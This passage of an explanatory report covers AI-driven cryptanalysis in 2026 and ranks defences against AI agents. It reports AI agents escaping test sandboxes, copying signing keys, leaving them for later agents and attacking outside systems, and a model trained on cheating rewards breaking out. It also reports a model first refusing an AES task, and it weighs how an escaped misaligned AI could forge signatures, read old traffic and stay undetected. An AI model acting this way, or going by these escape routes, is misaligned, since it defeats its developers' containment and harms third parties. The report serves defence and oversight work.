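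None of the mathematical tools was new. The theorem about symmetries was already in the literature, and a human expert could have made the same search. This is partly reassuring, because the contest exists to expose such weaknesses before anyone depends on a scheme, and people have broken other candidates without AI, including SIKE, with an attack that took an hour on a laptop. It is less reassuring for the many older and more obscure schemes that few experts have examined closely. If only a thorough search was missing, AI can now do one for about the price of a cheap zero-day.

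### The attack on a shortened AES

AES is a much harder target, and the result against it is much smaller. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles data in ten rounds. Cryptanalysts study shortened versions to estimate the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos improved an existing attack on the seven-round version.

In this kind of attack, called meet-in-the-middle, the attacker works forward from the original data and backward from the encrypted data, stores one set of partial results in a huge table and looks for a match. One stage of the earlier attack had to try 256 values of an unknown quantity. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same whichever value is right, so the attacker no longer has to guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but Mythos found other savings, and the whole attack became 200 to 800 times faster.

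That gain is eight to ten bits, and the best earlier attack of this type dates from 2013. The new attack still takes about 2⁸⁹ operations. It also requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ pieces of data chosen by the attacker, which would take 1.3 quadrillion years at a billion per second. Nobody can run the attack, so the speed-up is theoretical and AES users have no reason to change anything.

Mythos at first refused to try, citing AES's status as "the most-studied block cipher in existence". A researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need a good deal of prompting. Over the next three days, the researcher sent only three substantive messages, mostly to insist on something difficult, and the model found the fingerprint. It had written about a billion tokens (word fragments) by the time it finished refining the attack.

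Two researchers then spent nearly a month checking the result. Models produce many plausible attacks that turn out to be wrong, so checking is now the slow part of this research. Checking would slow a misaligned AI down much less. The AI would have no use for an attack it couldn't run, and it could test one that runs from start to finish, like the one on HAWK, by seeing whether it produces the key.

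Mythos did better against some less famous ciphers. LEA, an international standard for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of them took 2⁸⁶ operations, and Anthropic reports that Mythos found one that takes under an hour on a desktop computer. Mythos also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent. The full versions of both ciphers remain unbroken.

Symmetric ciphers like these may resist AI better than public-key methods. Their designers can use many rounds of deliberately messy scrambling, and can add more if an attack gets close. A public-key scheme needs a neat mathematical structure so that the owner of the private key can reverse an operation that everyone else can only perform in one direction. Attackers look for this kind of structure, such as the symmetry in HAWK's lattice.

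### Factoring records

In 1991, the company that sold RSA challenged the public to factor a list of numbers, each the product of two large primes. Several of these numbers were factored in 2026.

| Number | Size | Factored | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | 2020 | None reported |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | Early September 2026 | Accounts conflict |
| RSA-270 | 895 bits | 2026 | Unclear |
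| RSA-896 | 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | Claude adapted the software |

Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced the factors of RSA-260 and joked that the method was "good old paper and pencil". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that Lu seemed not to have used AI, though Cognition's AI system gave conflicting answers. It guessed that Lu had tried primes at random, which can't be right because there are about 3 × 10¹²⁷ primes of the necessary length. Later in September, kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reported in Slovak that graphics chips and AI agents had helped. The later account is more believable, but neither shows that AI was essential.

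AI's part in factoring RSA-896 is clearer. Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, says in *RSA-896* (2026) that the factoring was done "with Claude". Eisele reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026) that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs, and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That implies roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks these records, attributes all three 2026 results to faster engineering, not new mathematics.

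So the old method still sets the price of a larger key. For a number N, the method, called the general number field sieve, takes work that grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

Websites and software makers that use RSA generally use keys of at least 2,048 bits. By this formula, factoring a 2,048-bit key would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896, and *Is RSA broken?* gives the same estimate. At the speed of Weis's run, that would take a trillion GPU-years, or 10,000 years on a hundred million GPUs.

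Converting to bits of security gives a similar answer. *New RSA number factored* puts RSA-260 at 74 bits and a 2,048-bit key at 107, and calculates that the larger key is about 2³⁴, or 17 billion, times harder to factor. With the usual figure of 112 bits for a 2,048-bit key, it is 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, times harder. The two estimates differ by a factor of 16, but this makes no practical difference because the key is far out of reach under either one.

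By the same formula, a shorter, 1,024-bit key is only about 30 times as hard to factor as RSA-896 and would take some 900 GPU-years. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $16 million, not counting the large amount of memory that the last stage needs. A leading state agency could probably afford it for a valuable key. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents working with cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor such keys and cut the cost of forging signatures with them. Experts have warned against 1,024-bit keys for years, so this is another old weakness with a publicly known fix.

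All these estimates assume that nobody finds a better method than the number field sieve. A better method would invalidate them, and recent events have made that assumption less certain.

### A theoretical attack on the new standards

On 30 November, Anthropic released several results about lattice cryptography from unreleased Claude models. The most important was an attack on *module lattices*, a family of highly structured lattices that underlies two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. The attack needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has.

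The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), an outside panel of cryptographers that assesses such claims, reviewed the attack in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It confirmed that the attack matters in theory, because the computation required grows far more slowly with the size of the lattice than experts had believed. If n is the size of each structured component, they had expected the computation to grow roughly like 2ⁿ, but for the new attack it grows more like n^(log n). Ignoring constants, going from n = 256 to n = 1,024 would raise the first from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴, but the second only from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰.

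The standards withstand this attack because the true exponent also contains a factor that depends on the number of components. At the sizes people use, this factor makes the attack require far too much computation. According to CIRG, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding components while n stays fixed at 256, so the improvement doesn't apply directly to how they scale. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, also concludes that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

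CIRG nevertheless expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will extend it to practical sizes. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG does mention separate attacks that run on ordinary computers and are only slightly faster than exponential ones. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, which many cryptographers had treated as safe.

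### The disclosures of December 2026

Two days after the lattice results, the American government issued a warning about a different matter, but nobody reported this for another three days. The public accounts come from different sources and should be considered separately.

The first is a press release of 2 December from the NSA, addressed to the owners of military and classified systems. The NSA says that AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. It calls these findings, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat". It also says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and that the signatures protecting firmware, the software built into devices, may be impossible to update over a device's lifetime.

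On the same day, the NSA also signed a joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber office. It says the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". In *Confused by warnings?*, Kobie (2026) took the two documents to mean that American agencies couldn't agree.

Both statements can probably be true. A weakness can be significant without being immediate or widespread, for example if an attack is too expensive to run today but likely to get cheaper. The stronger wording also counts the quantum threat and addresses people who must keep secrets for decades. But "immediate and widespread" is a cautious phrase that, read literally, would still allow an immediate threat to a few important targets.

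The third account is a joint statement with OpenAI that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. In it, the companies say that each of them, independently of the other, discovered weaknesses in cryptography that internet security partly depends on while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so finding them is cryptanalysis in the narrow sense, and updating a software library would not remove them. The companies say that there is no immediate threat to the public, that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, and that the findings are unrelated to the lattice papers.

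The next day, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gave a fourth account in Axios, based on private conversations. It reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making faster progress than they expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration had asked them to pause this work, and VandeHei couldn't establish whether they all did. The joint statement mentions no pause, and argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

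The company statement and the Axios report are consistent if the labs have found a weakness but not a practical break. HAWK's larger keys, for example, lost much of their strength but still can't be broken in practice. However, it is unclear whether the labs would need "enough computing power" only once, to discover a better method that any number of copies could then use with little computing power, or again for every key. A runaway AI with little hardware could exploit a method that needed it only once, if it got hold of that method, but could do almost nothing with one that needed it for every key.

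### What the companies have kept secret

None of the official documents specifies which algorithms are affected, what resources an attack requires, how much faster it is than older attacks, or whether anybody has run it against a real key. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

The new standards replace existing public-key methods, and the companies say that switching to them avoids the weaknesses, so the affected systems are probably among RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography. Symmetric ciphers such as AES are unlikely to be affected, because the switch would leave them in place.

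The NSA's technical guidance is harder to interpret. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agency tells operators to find and remove several methods used for websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. But the government had never approved those methods for its most sensitive systems, so their removal isn't evidence of a new attack. The guidance also suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change. The NSA would be unlikely to recommend that if it knew of an attack that broke RSA at every key size. The advice is consistent with a weakness that longer keys would fix, or one that affects only elliptic curves. The agency may also have worded its advice to avoid revealing what it knows.

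Outsiders can't check the reassurances by running code, as they could with the attack on HAWK. The sources also aren't independent of one another, because the government based its assessment partly on what the companies told it, and the companies consulted the government about what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements of 5 December as a coordinated effort to calm fears after a confusing week in which cryptocurrencies fell sharply. The government and the companies had reasons to sound calm, but they also had reasons not to lie outright, since a practical attack revealed soon afterwards would destroy their credibility.

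Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in several years' time, and now intend to do it in the first half of 2027. This is the best evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously, because the work is expensive and disruptive. It suggests they think a practical attack could come within a few years, though they may also want to set an example.

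### What a break would give an AI

A practical break of a common public-key scheme would give a misaligned AI something quite different from a stolen password. The break's usefulness would depend on whether the scheme was for agreeing on keys or for signing.

| | Stolen password | Broken key agreement | Broken signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recorded traffic | Only what the account still holds | Readable | Usually still safe |
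| Logging in as someone | One account | Only with a password found in the traffic | Any account that relies on signed tokens |
| Malicious updates | Only from a software maker's account | No | Yes, if the AI can deliver them |
| Traces | A login record | None from listening | A forgery that passes every check |
| Remedy | Change the password | Replace the scheme | Replace the scheme |

The clearest advantage of a mathematical break is that it would let an AI read old traffic. Most modern connections use a fresh key each time and then discard it, so a thief who steals a server's long-term key next year can't decrypt traffic recorded this year. A mathematical break would recover each discarded key from the messages used to create it. Replacing the scheme would protect new connections but not old recordings. The AI would need those recordings, though, and the organisations with large collections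 are mostly intelligence agencies. A copy of the AI that had just escaped would have to start its own collection or steal one.

Forged signatures would be more useful for taking control of machines. Flame's makers used one forged certificate to make updates sent by infected computers look as if they came from Microsoft. An AI that could calculate signing keys from public verification keys could forge updates from any company that signed them with the broken scheme. It could also impersonate any website or online service that used the scheme to prove its identity, including many at once. OpenAI's agents had to take over a server before they could copy its signing key, but an intruder who could calculate that key could make the same login tokens without access to the server.

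A stolen key is also easier to deal with than a broken scheme. A company that discovers a theft can cancel the key and issue another, but if the scheme is broken, the attacker can calculate the new key too. The company then has to change the scheme, and its customers' devices have to accept the change. This is why the NSA singled out firmware. A device that can only check signatures made with the old scheme will keep accepting forgeries until somebody replaces the device.

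Whether an AI would first read recorded connections or forge software signatures depends on the price per key. Suppose each key cost $1 million to calculate. Reading 10,000 recorded connections, each with its own key, would cost $10 billion. Calculating a software maker's signing key would cost $1 million, however many customers the maker had. An expensive break would therefore threaten signatures long before it threatened ordinary people's messages. If the price fell to $1 per key, reading the 10,000 connections would cost $10,000, less than the cheapest zero-day in RAND's survey.

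A break would leave fewer traces than most intrusions, but its effects might still reveal it. Unlike a decrypted recording, a forged update sits on the victim's machine, where an investigator may find a valid signature on a program that the maker never wrote. Investigators would first suspect a stolen key. If forged updates appeared from several unrelated makers, people would begin to suspect the mathematics, and the AI would lose its advantage. Stealing cryptocurrency would be even riskier because the transactions are public. Prices fell in early December while investors were still working out what the warnings meant, so if an AI visibly forged owners' signatures, the coins it stole might end up worth very little.

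### What a break would not give it

Breaking a public-key scheme wouldn't let an AI decrypt a company's AES-encrypted files unless it could recover the AES key, for instance because the key had been sent over a connection protected by the broken scheme. The break also wouldn't reveal passwords that were never sent over such a connection.

The AI would also still have to reach its target. A forged update does nothing until a machine downloads it, so the AI would usually need to control the maker's distribution server or, as with Flame, a machine on the victim's network. A forged login token is no use against a system that accepts connections only from inside a building. Once the AI is in, it has only the forged identity's permissions, and monitoring software can detect unusual behaviour whether the login was stolen, forged or genuine.

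An AI inside its developer's network might gain little from breaking cryptography, because encryption is rarely an obstacle there. A forged administrator's token would help if the AI's own permissions were too narrow, but OpenAI's agents got such tokens by exploiting a faulty check and by copying keys.

An internal model has an unusual advantage because it may be the model that found the weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to their findings, tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. Restricting the documents would stop a person from copying the method, but another copy of the same model might still work it out again if it could use enough of the company's computers unnoticed. The HAWK attack took 60 hours. Research that needs far more computing power would be much harder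 to hide.

Even if a model had a practical way to break the cryptography, it would still have to transfer a very large file without the monitoring team noticing in order to steal its own weights.

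## Which defences to put first

Most of the footholds that AI agents gained in 2026 have familiar remedies. Martin reports that the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen AI-assisted attackers do. Deciding which remedies to pay for first is harder. In May 2026, the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US made dozens of recommendations to organisations that use AI agents (Australian Signals Directorate, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026). They didn't rank the recommendations or estimate how many break-ins each would prevent.

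The incidents suggest a rough order. A company that tests AI agents should secure the sandbox first, because a mistake there exposes everyone else. Other organisations should start with logins, leaked credentials and unpatched software. Both then need barriers that still hold when an agent finds a flaw nobody knew about. Replacing old cryptography also has to begin early, because it takes a long time.

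### Checking that the sandbox is sealed

In the three incidents Anthropic reported in July, Claude reached the internet through a connection somebody had left open by mistake. A program inside the sandbox could have revealed the mistake within seconds by trying to reach an outside address. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. The sandbox should allow one outside connection, to the model itself, and the testers should keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox. They should also have the model try to escape before the evaluation, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

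Anthropic also searched its own recent tests. It found no case of a model breaking out of its internal sandboxes, but it found several misconfigurations that models had used. None led to a break-in outside the sandbox, but they show that mistakes were not limited to one outside firm.

Testers have to check what each service inside a sandbox can reach, as well as what the sandbox can reach directly. OpenAI's sandbox had no direct internet connection, so a simple connection test would have missed its weakness. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to get online. The agent then went through the package service, which could reach more of the network than the agent could.

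OpenAI now puts two layers of network isolation around its riskier tests, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster of machines it runs on. Other controls are meant to stop a program from changing its own network limits. In October, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA recommended similar measures in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), including a strict list of permitted connections and a monitored gateway for any traffic that has to leave. They also advised developers to verify containment before restarting agents after an incident. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back online the next day.

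The American guidance is voluntary. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used for AI tests.

### Fewer shared services

OpenAI's package service gave the agents a message board, a route to the internet and a signing key. A service that many agents share is a valuable target because one flaw affects every user and agents can leave files there for each other. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning machines that the operator destroys after one task. Destroying a machine also removes anything an agent has hidden on it.

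OpenAI's records show that rebuilding the package service achieved little. On 6 July, after the rebuild, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the service failed. Another attempt succeeded about 35 hours later, even though the hacking tests were paused for part of that time. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI removed the service from its research agents' environment. Anthropic has also retired some shared internal services.

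Removing a service can keep agents from getting software they need for their work. A developer can install the likely packages in advance, but an agent that needs a different one may be unable to finish its task. Impossible tasks were part of the reason OpenAI's agents started looking for ways out.

### Credentials that expire and do little

The Five Eyes agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, only the permissions its task requires, and credentials that expire when the job ends. OpenAI's agents all used the same credential for the package service. A shared credential makes it hard to tell from the logs which agent did what, and an operator can't cancel it for one agent without cutting off the rest.

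A token that expires after an hour gives a thief much less time than the year-long tokens that agents got the package service to issue on 9 July. But at the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents could still take nearly 150 actions in that hour.

Expiry doesn't help if the intruder can make new tokens, as OpenAI's agents could once they had copied the signing key. A company can prevent the copying by keeping the key in separate hardware that signs tokens but never releases it. An intruder who controls the server can still ask the hardware for signatures, but loses that ability when the company regains control. The agents that got back in on 19 July relied on a copy of the key that earlier agents had left behind.

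Narrow permissions limit the damage from a break-in, however the intruder got in. Australian Signals Directorate guidance gives the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An intruder takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs record only the actions of a trusted agent. If the agent had narrower permissions, the intruder could do much less. Narrow permissions are tedious to maintain, because staff tend to add permissions when something doesn't work and rarely remove them later.

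Cancelling exposed credentials is quicker. Scanning software searches code, documents and public datasets for text that resembles a password or token. The owner must then cancel the credential, because deleting it from one page doesn't stop other copies from working. The 14 Hugging Face tokens still worked when an agent found them in a public dataset, and cancelling them would have prevented the agent from using them. According to Martin, the NCSC warns that AI can take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

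A company can do this for its customers too. The 14 tokens belonged to Hugging Face's users, and a company that issues tokens in a recognisable format can search public places for them and cancel them itself. Scanners miss credentials in unusual formats and can't search private material, such as the old email that revealed the insurance company's server login.

### Stronger logins and a second person

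Multifactor authentication is the one defence here with good measurements. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Romero and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) studied business accounts with suspicious activity and estimated that a second login check cut the risk of a takeover by 99.2%, and by 98.6% when the password had already leaked. At the second rate, if 1,000 accounts with leaked passwords would otherwise have been taken over, about 14 still would be.

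The type of check matters most when an attacker targets a particular person. Google's Kurt Thomas and Angelika Moscicki reported in 2019 that codes sent by text message blocked 76% of targeted attacks, prompts on the user's phone blocked 90%, and physical security keys blocked all of them. Both companies measured logins to their own services, mostly against human attackers, so the exact rates may not hold for AI agents.

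If a victim types a code into a fake website, the attacker can immediately enter it on the real one. Security keys do better because they sign a message that includes the address of the site requesting the signature, so a signature made for the fake site is useless on the real one. Agencies call this *phishing-resistant* login. In November, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) urged organisations to adopt it.

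Such a login would not have protected the insurance company's archive, because the backup program used a token and programs have no phone or security key. It might not have protected the adjuster's mailbox either, because the intruder who persuaded the clerk to reset a password could also have asked the clerk to register a new security key. The help desk needs a rule that before making either change, the clerk calls the adjuster back on a number already on file or gets a manager's approval.

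The Five Eyes agencies recommend the same kind of check on AI agents. They say a person should approve any action that could do serious harm if it were a mistake, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting important records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

There are no comparable measurements for human approval. The maintainer who refused Mythos 5's malicious code is one success, but reviewers also make mistakes, and an agent can keep asking. If a reviewer wrongly approves 5% of harmful requests, an agent that makes 20 of them gets at least one through with probability

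1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Approval works better if it covers only a few important actions and if several refusals in a row count as a warning.

### Patching what is exposed first

In June, CISA (2026) ordered American federal agencies to sort the security flaws in their systems by four criteria: whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws quickly, within three days according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*, and may postpone the rest.

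If attacks on a flaw arrived at a steady rate from the day its fix came out, installing the fix in three days instead of the median of 43 that Verizon reports would avoid about 93% of them. In practice attackers may strike within hours, and an update doesn't remove an intruder who has already used the flaw, so CISA also requires agencies, in some cases, to check whether somebody broke in before they installed the fix.

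British advice has become even more urgent. After AI models got through the Zero Energy range, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC wants organisations to patch within hours and expose fewer systems to the internet. Reducing exposure is often more realistic, because a company that can't test and install an update in an afternoon may still be able to take a management page off the internet if nobody outside needs it.

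The number of updates will make this harder. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers flaws that have been in software for years, The Record reports. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations urged everyone to fix existing weaknesses during what they called "the defenders' window" (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve*). In September, Martin wrote that software makers had issued fixes at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks, which was some evidence for such a window. By late November, the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in attacks, so the window may already be closing.

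### Barriers for flaws nobody knows about

Fast patching doesn't protect against a zero-day until a fix exists. When zero-days were scarce, most organisations could reasonably accept that risk and focus on known gaps. Known gaps should still come first, because they are the easiest to exploit. In its November alert, CISA said that attackers' AI tools had increased the speed and scale of attacks but not changed the techniques or the weaknesses they targeted.

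But once an organisation has closed those gaps, patching a little faster is worth less than making sure that one new flaw doesn't give an attacker access to everything. NIST, NSA and CISA now tell developers to design their security assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit vulnerabilities.

| Defence | Against a stolen password | Against a zero-day | Against forged signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
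| Phishing-resistant login | Strong | None if the flaw avoids the login | None if it uses the broken scheme |
| Fast patching | None | None until there is a fix | None |
| Expiring credentials | Limit how long stolen access lasts | Limit the use of credentials found later | None if the intruder can sign new ones |
| Narrow permissions | Limit the damage | Limit it unless the flaw gives full control | Weak if the intruder can forge an administrator's token |
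| Network isolation | Blocks logins from outside | Strong unless the flaw is in the barrier | Strong unless the barrier relies on signatures |
| Detection and stopping | Depends on unusual behaviour | Depends on unusual behaviour | Depends on unusual behaviour |

Several barriers give better protection than one only if they don't fail together. Four independent barriers, each with a 10% chance of failing, let an agent through only once in 10,000 attempts. But suppose all four trust the same login server, and the agent has a 2% chance of taking over that server. Its chance of getting through is now

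0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 2.01%,

about 200 times higher. A fifth barrier that trusts the same server would lower this by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Money for a fifth barrier would be better spent on making one of the first four independent of the server.

OpenAI similarly concluded from its own incident that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". Independent controls have separate credentials, different software and administrators who can't change every layer. They are expensive, and companies often overestimate how independent their controls are, because two products from different makers may contain the same library.

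### Authority to stop a run

An agent that can try indefinitely will eventually get past most barriers, so someone has to be able to stop it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s and leads the operators to stop the agent with probability d, and the agent otherwise tries again. Its chance of succeeding before they stop it is

s / (s + d).

If s is 0.1% and nobody ever intervenes, the agent is certain to succeed eventually. Its chance of eventually succeeding falls to 9% if d is 1%, and to 1% if d is 10%. An alert that doesn't lead anyone to stop the agent, like OpenAI's on 27 June, leaves d unchanged.

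OpenAI has since changed its rules so that staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents would take about 70 actions in that time. Anthropic's new system acts sooner. It blocks the suspicious action, ends the task and then alerts a person. Staff should also be able to stop a whole group of agents at once, because stopping one achieves little if hundreds of others have read its messages.

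OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, about its own product, and the June alert shows that a timely warning alone is not enough.

Automatic stopping can also do harm when it is triggered wrongly. A developer that wrongly ends a test loses some computing time, but a hospital that wrongly disconnects a server may lose access to patients' records. CISA advises organisations to decide in advance who may take which emergency measures and to practise them, so that staff can act at night without first having to find a manager.

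Attackers' AI tools are fairly easy to detect at the moment because they make a lot of noise. The NCSC warns that this could change if somebody builds quieter ones. A misaligned AI that wanted to keep its access would also have a reason to be quiet.

### The model's own conduct

Anthropic argues that containment and monitoring catch dangerous actions but don't address why a model takes them. A model that stays within its limits won't use an open connection to attack a third party, even if every other barrier has failed. Its conduct is therefore a separate layer of defence that applies wherever the model runs.

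To test how training affects this layer, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training exercises in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. The same model before that training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that careless training can make a model more dangerous, but weaker evidence that careful training makes one safe, because Mythos 5 still attacked outsiders after Anthropic had spent the spring removing flawed exercises.

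Some improvements take little effort. Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each task has a solution and to state the limits as instructions. An explicit instruction not to attack also stopped Mythos 5 in most of AISI's replays.

Good conduct still isn't a reason to relax the other layers. Clear limits probably help most with a reckless model, which may not have given them much weight. An AI with aims of its own might behave well in every test and try to escape only when it expected to succeed, which is the case the developer built the sandbox for.

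### When to replace old cryptography

Intruders rarely get in by breaking encryption, so ranking defences by how common each attack is would put the move to post-quantum cryptography near the bottom. The argument for starting now is that replacing public-key cryptography across a large organisation takes years, and the replacement can't protect traffic that somebody has already recorded.

The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed this as an inequality. Suppose the replacement will take m years, the information has to stay secret for s years, and someone will be able to break the old scheme in b years. Some recorded traffic will become readable while it is still sensitive if

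m + s > b.

Suppose the insurance company needs five years to replace its cryptography, and a break is 15 years away. Medical records that must stay private for 30 years are already at risk, because 5 + 30 is more than 15. Finishing in one year would keep four more years of records out of an eavesdropper's archive. A password that changes every three months is not at risk, because it will have expired long before the break. The urgency depends on how long the data must stay private and on when the break comes, which nobody knows. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December are a reason to think it may come sooner than people had assumed.

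Signatures have a different deadline because an attacker can't forge them until the scheme is broken. Replacing the scheme before then is enough, unless the organisation owns devices that it can't update. For those devices, such as a building controller that lasts 20 years, s is the device's remaining life, and the same inequality applies.

The signature deadline is probably the more important one against a misaligned AI, because an AI that had just escaped would have no archive of recorded traffic to decrypt.

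The main objection, and a fair one, is that this work takes people away from fixing more basic failures. Anthropic could temporarily move about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but most organisations have only a few people who could do any of it. An insurer that spent a year replacing its cryptography while its help desk still reset passwords for anyone who asked would be no harder to break into that year.

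But an ordinary company doesn't have to do most of the work itself, because makers of browsers, operating systems and cloud services can deliver the new methods through updates it should be installing anyway. The company can list where it still uses old cryptography, start by protecting information that must stay secret for decades, and refuse to buy long-lived equipment whose signature scheme it can't replace. Making the list may also reveal weaknesses that criminals can exploit today, such as the RC4 cipher blamed in the Ascension case. The company can do all this without delaying a new rule for the help desk.

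The new schemes have had less testing than the old ones, and the attack on HAWK showed why that is a risk. A company can reduce the risk by agreeing on keys with an old method and a new one together, so that an eavesdropper has to break both.

Several other defences also depend on public-key signatures. Security keys sign each login, and the Five Eyes agencies want agents to have their own cryptographic keys and to accept only signed commands. If all of these used the same signature scheme, one practical break of that scheme would defeat them all, much as taking over the shared login server would defeat all four barriers.
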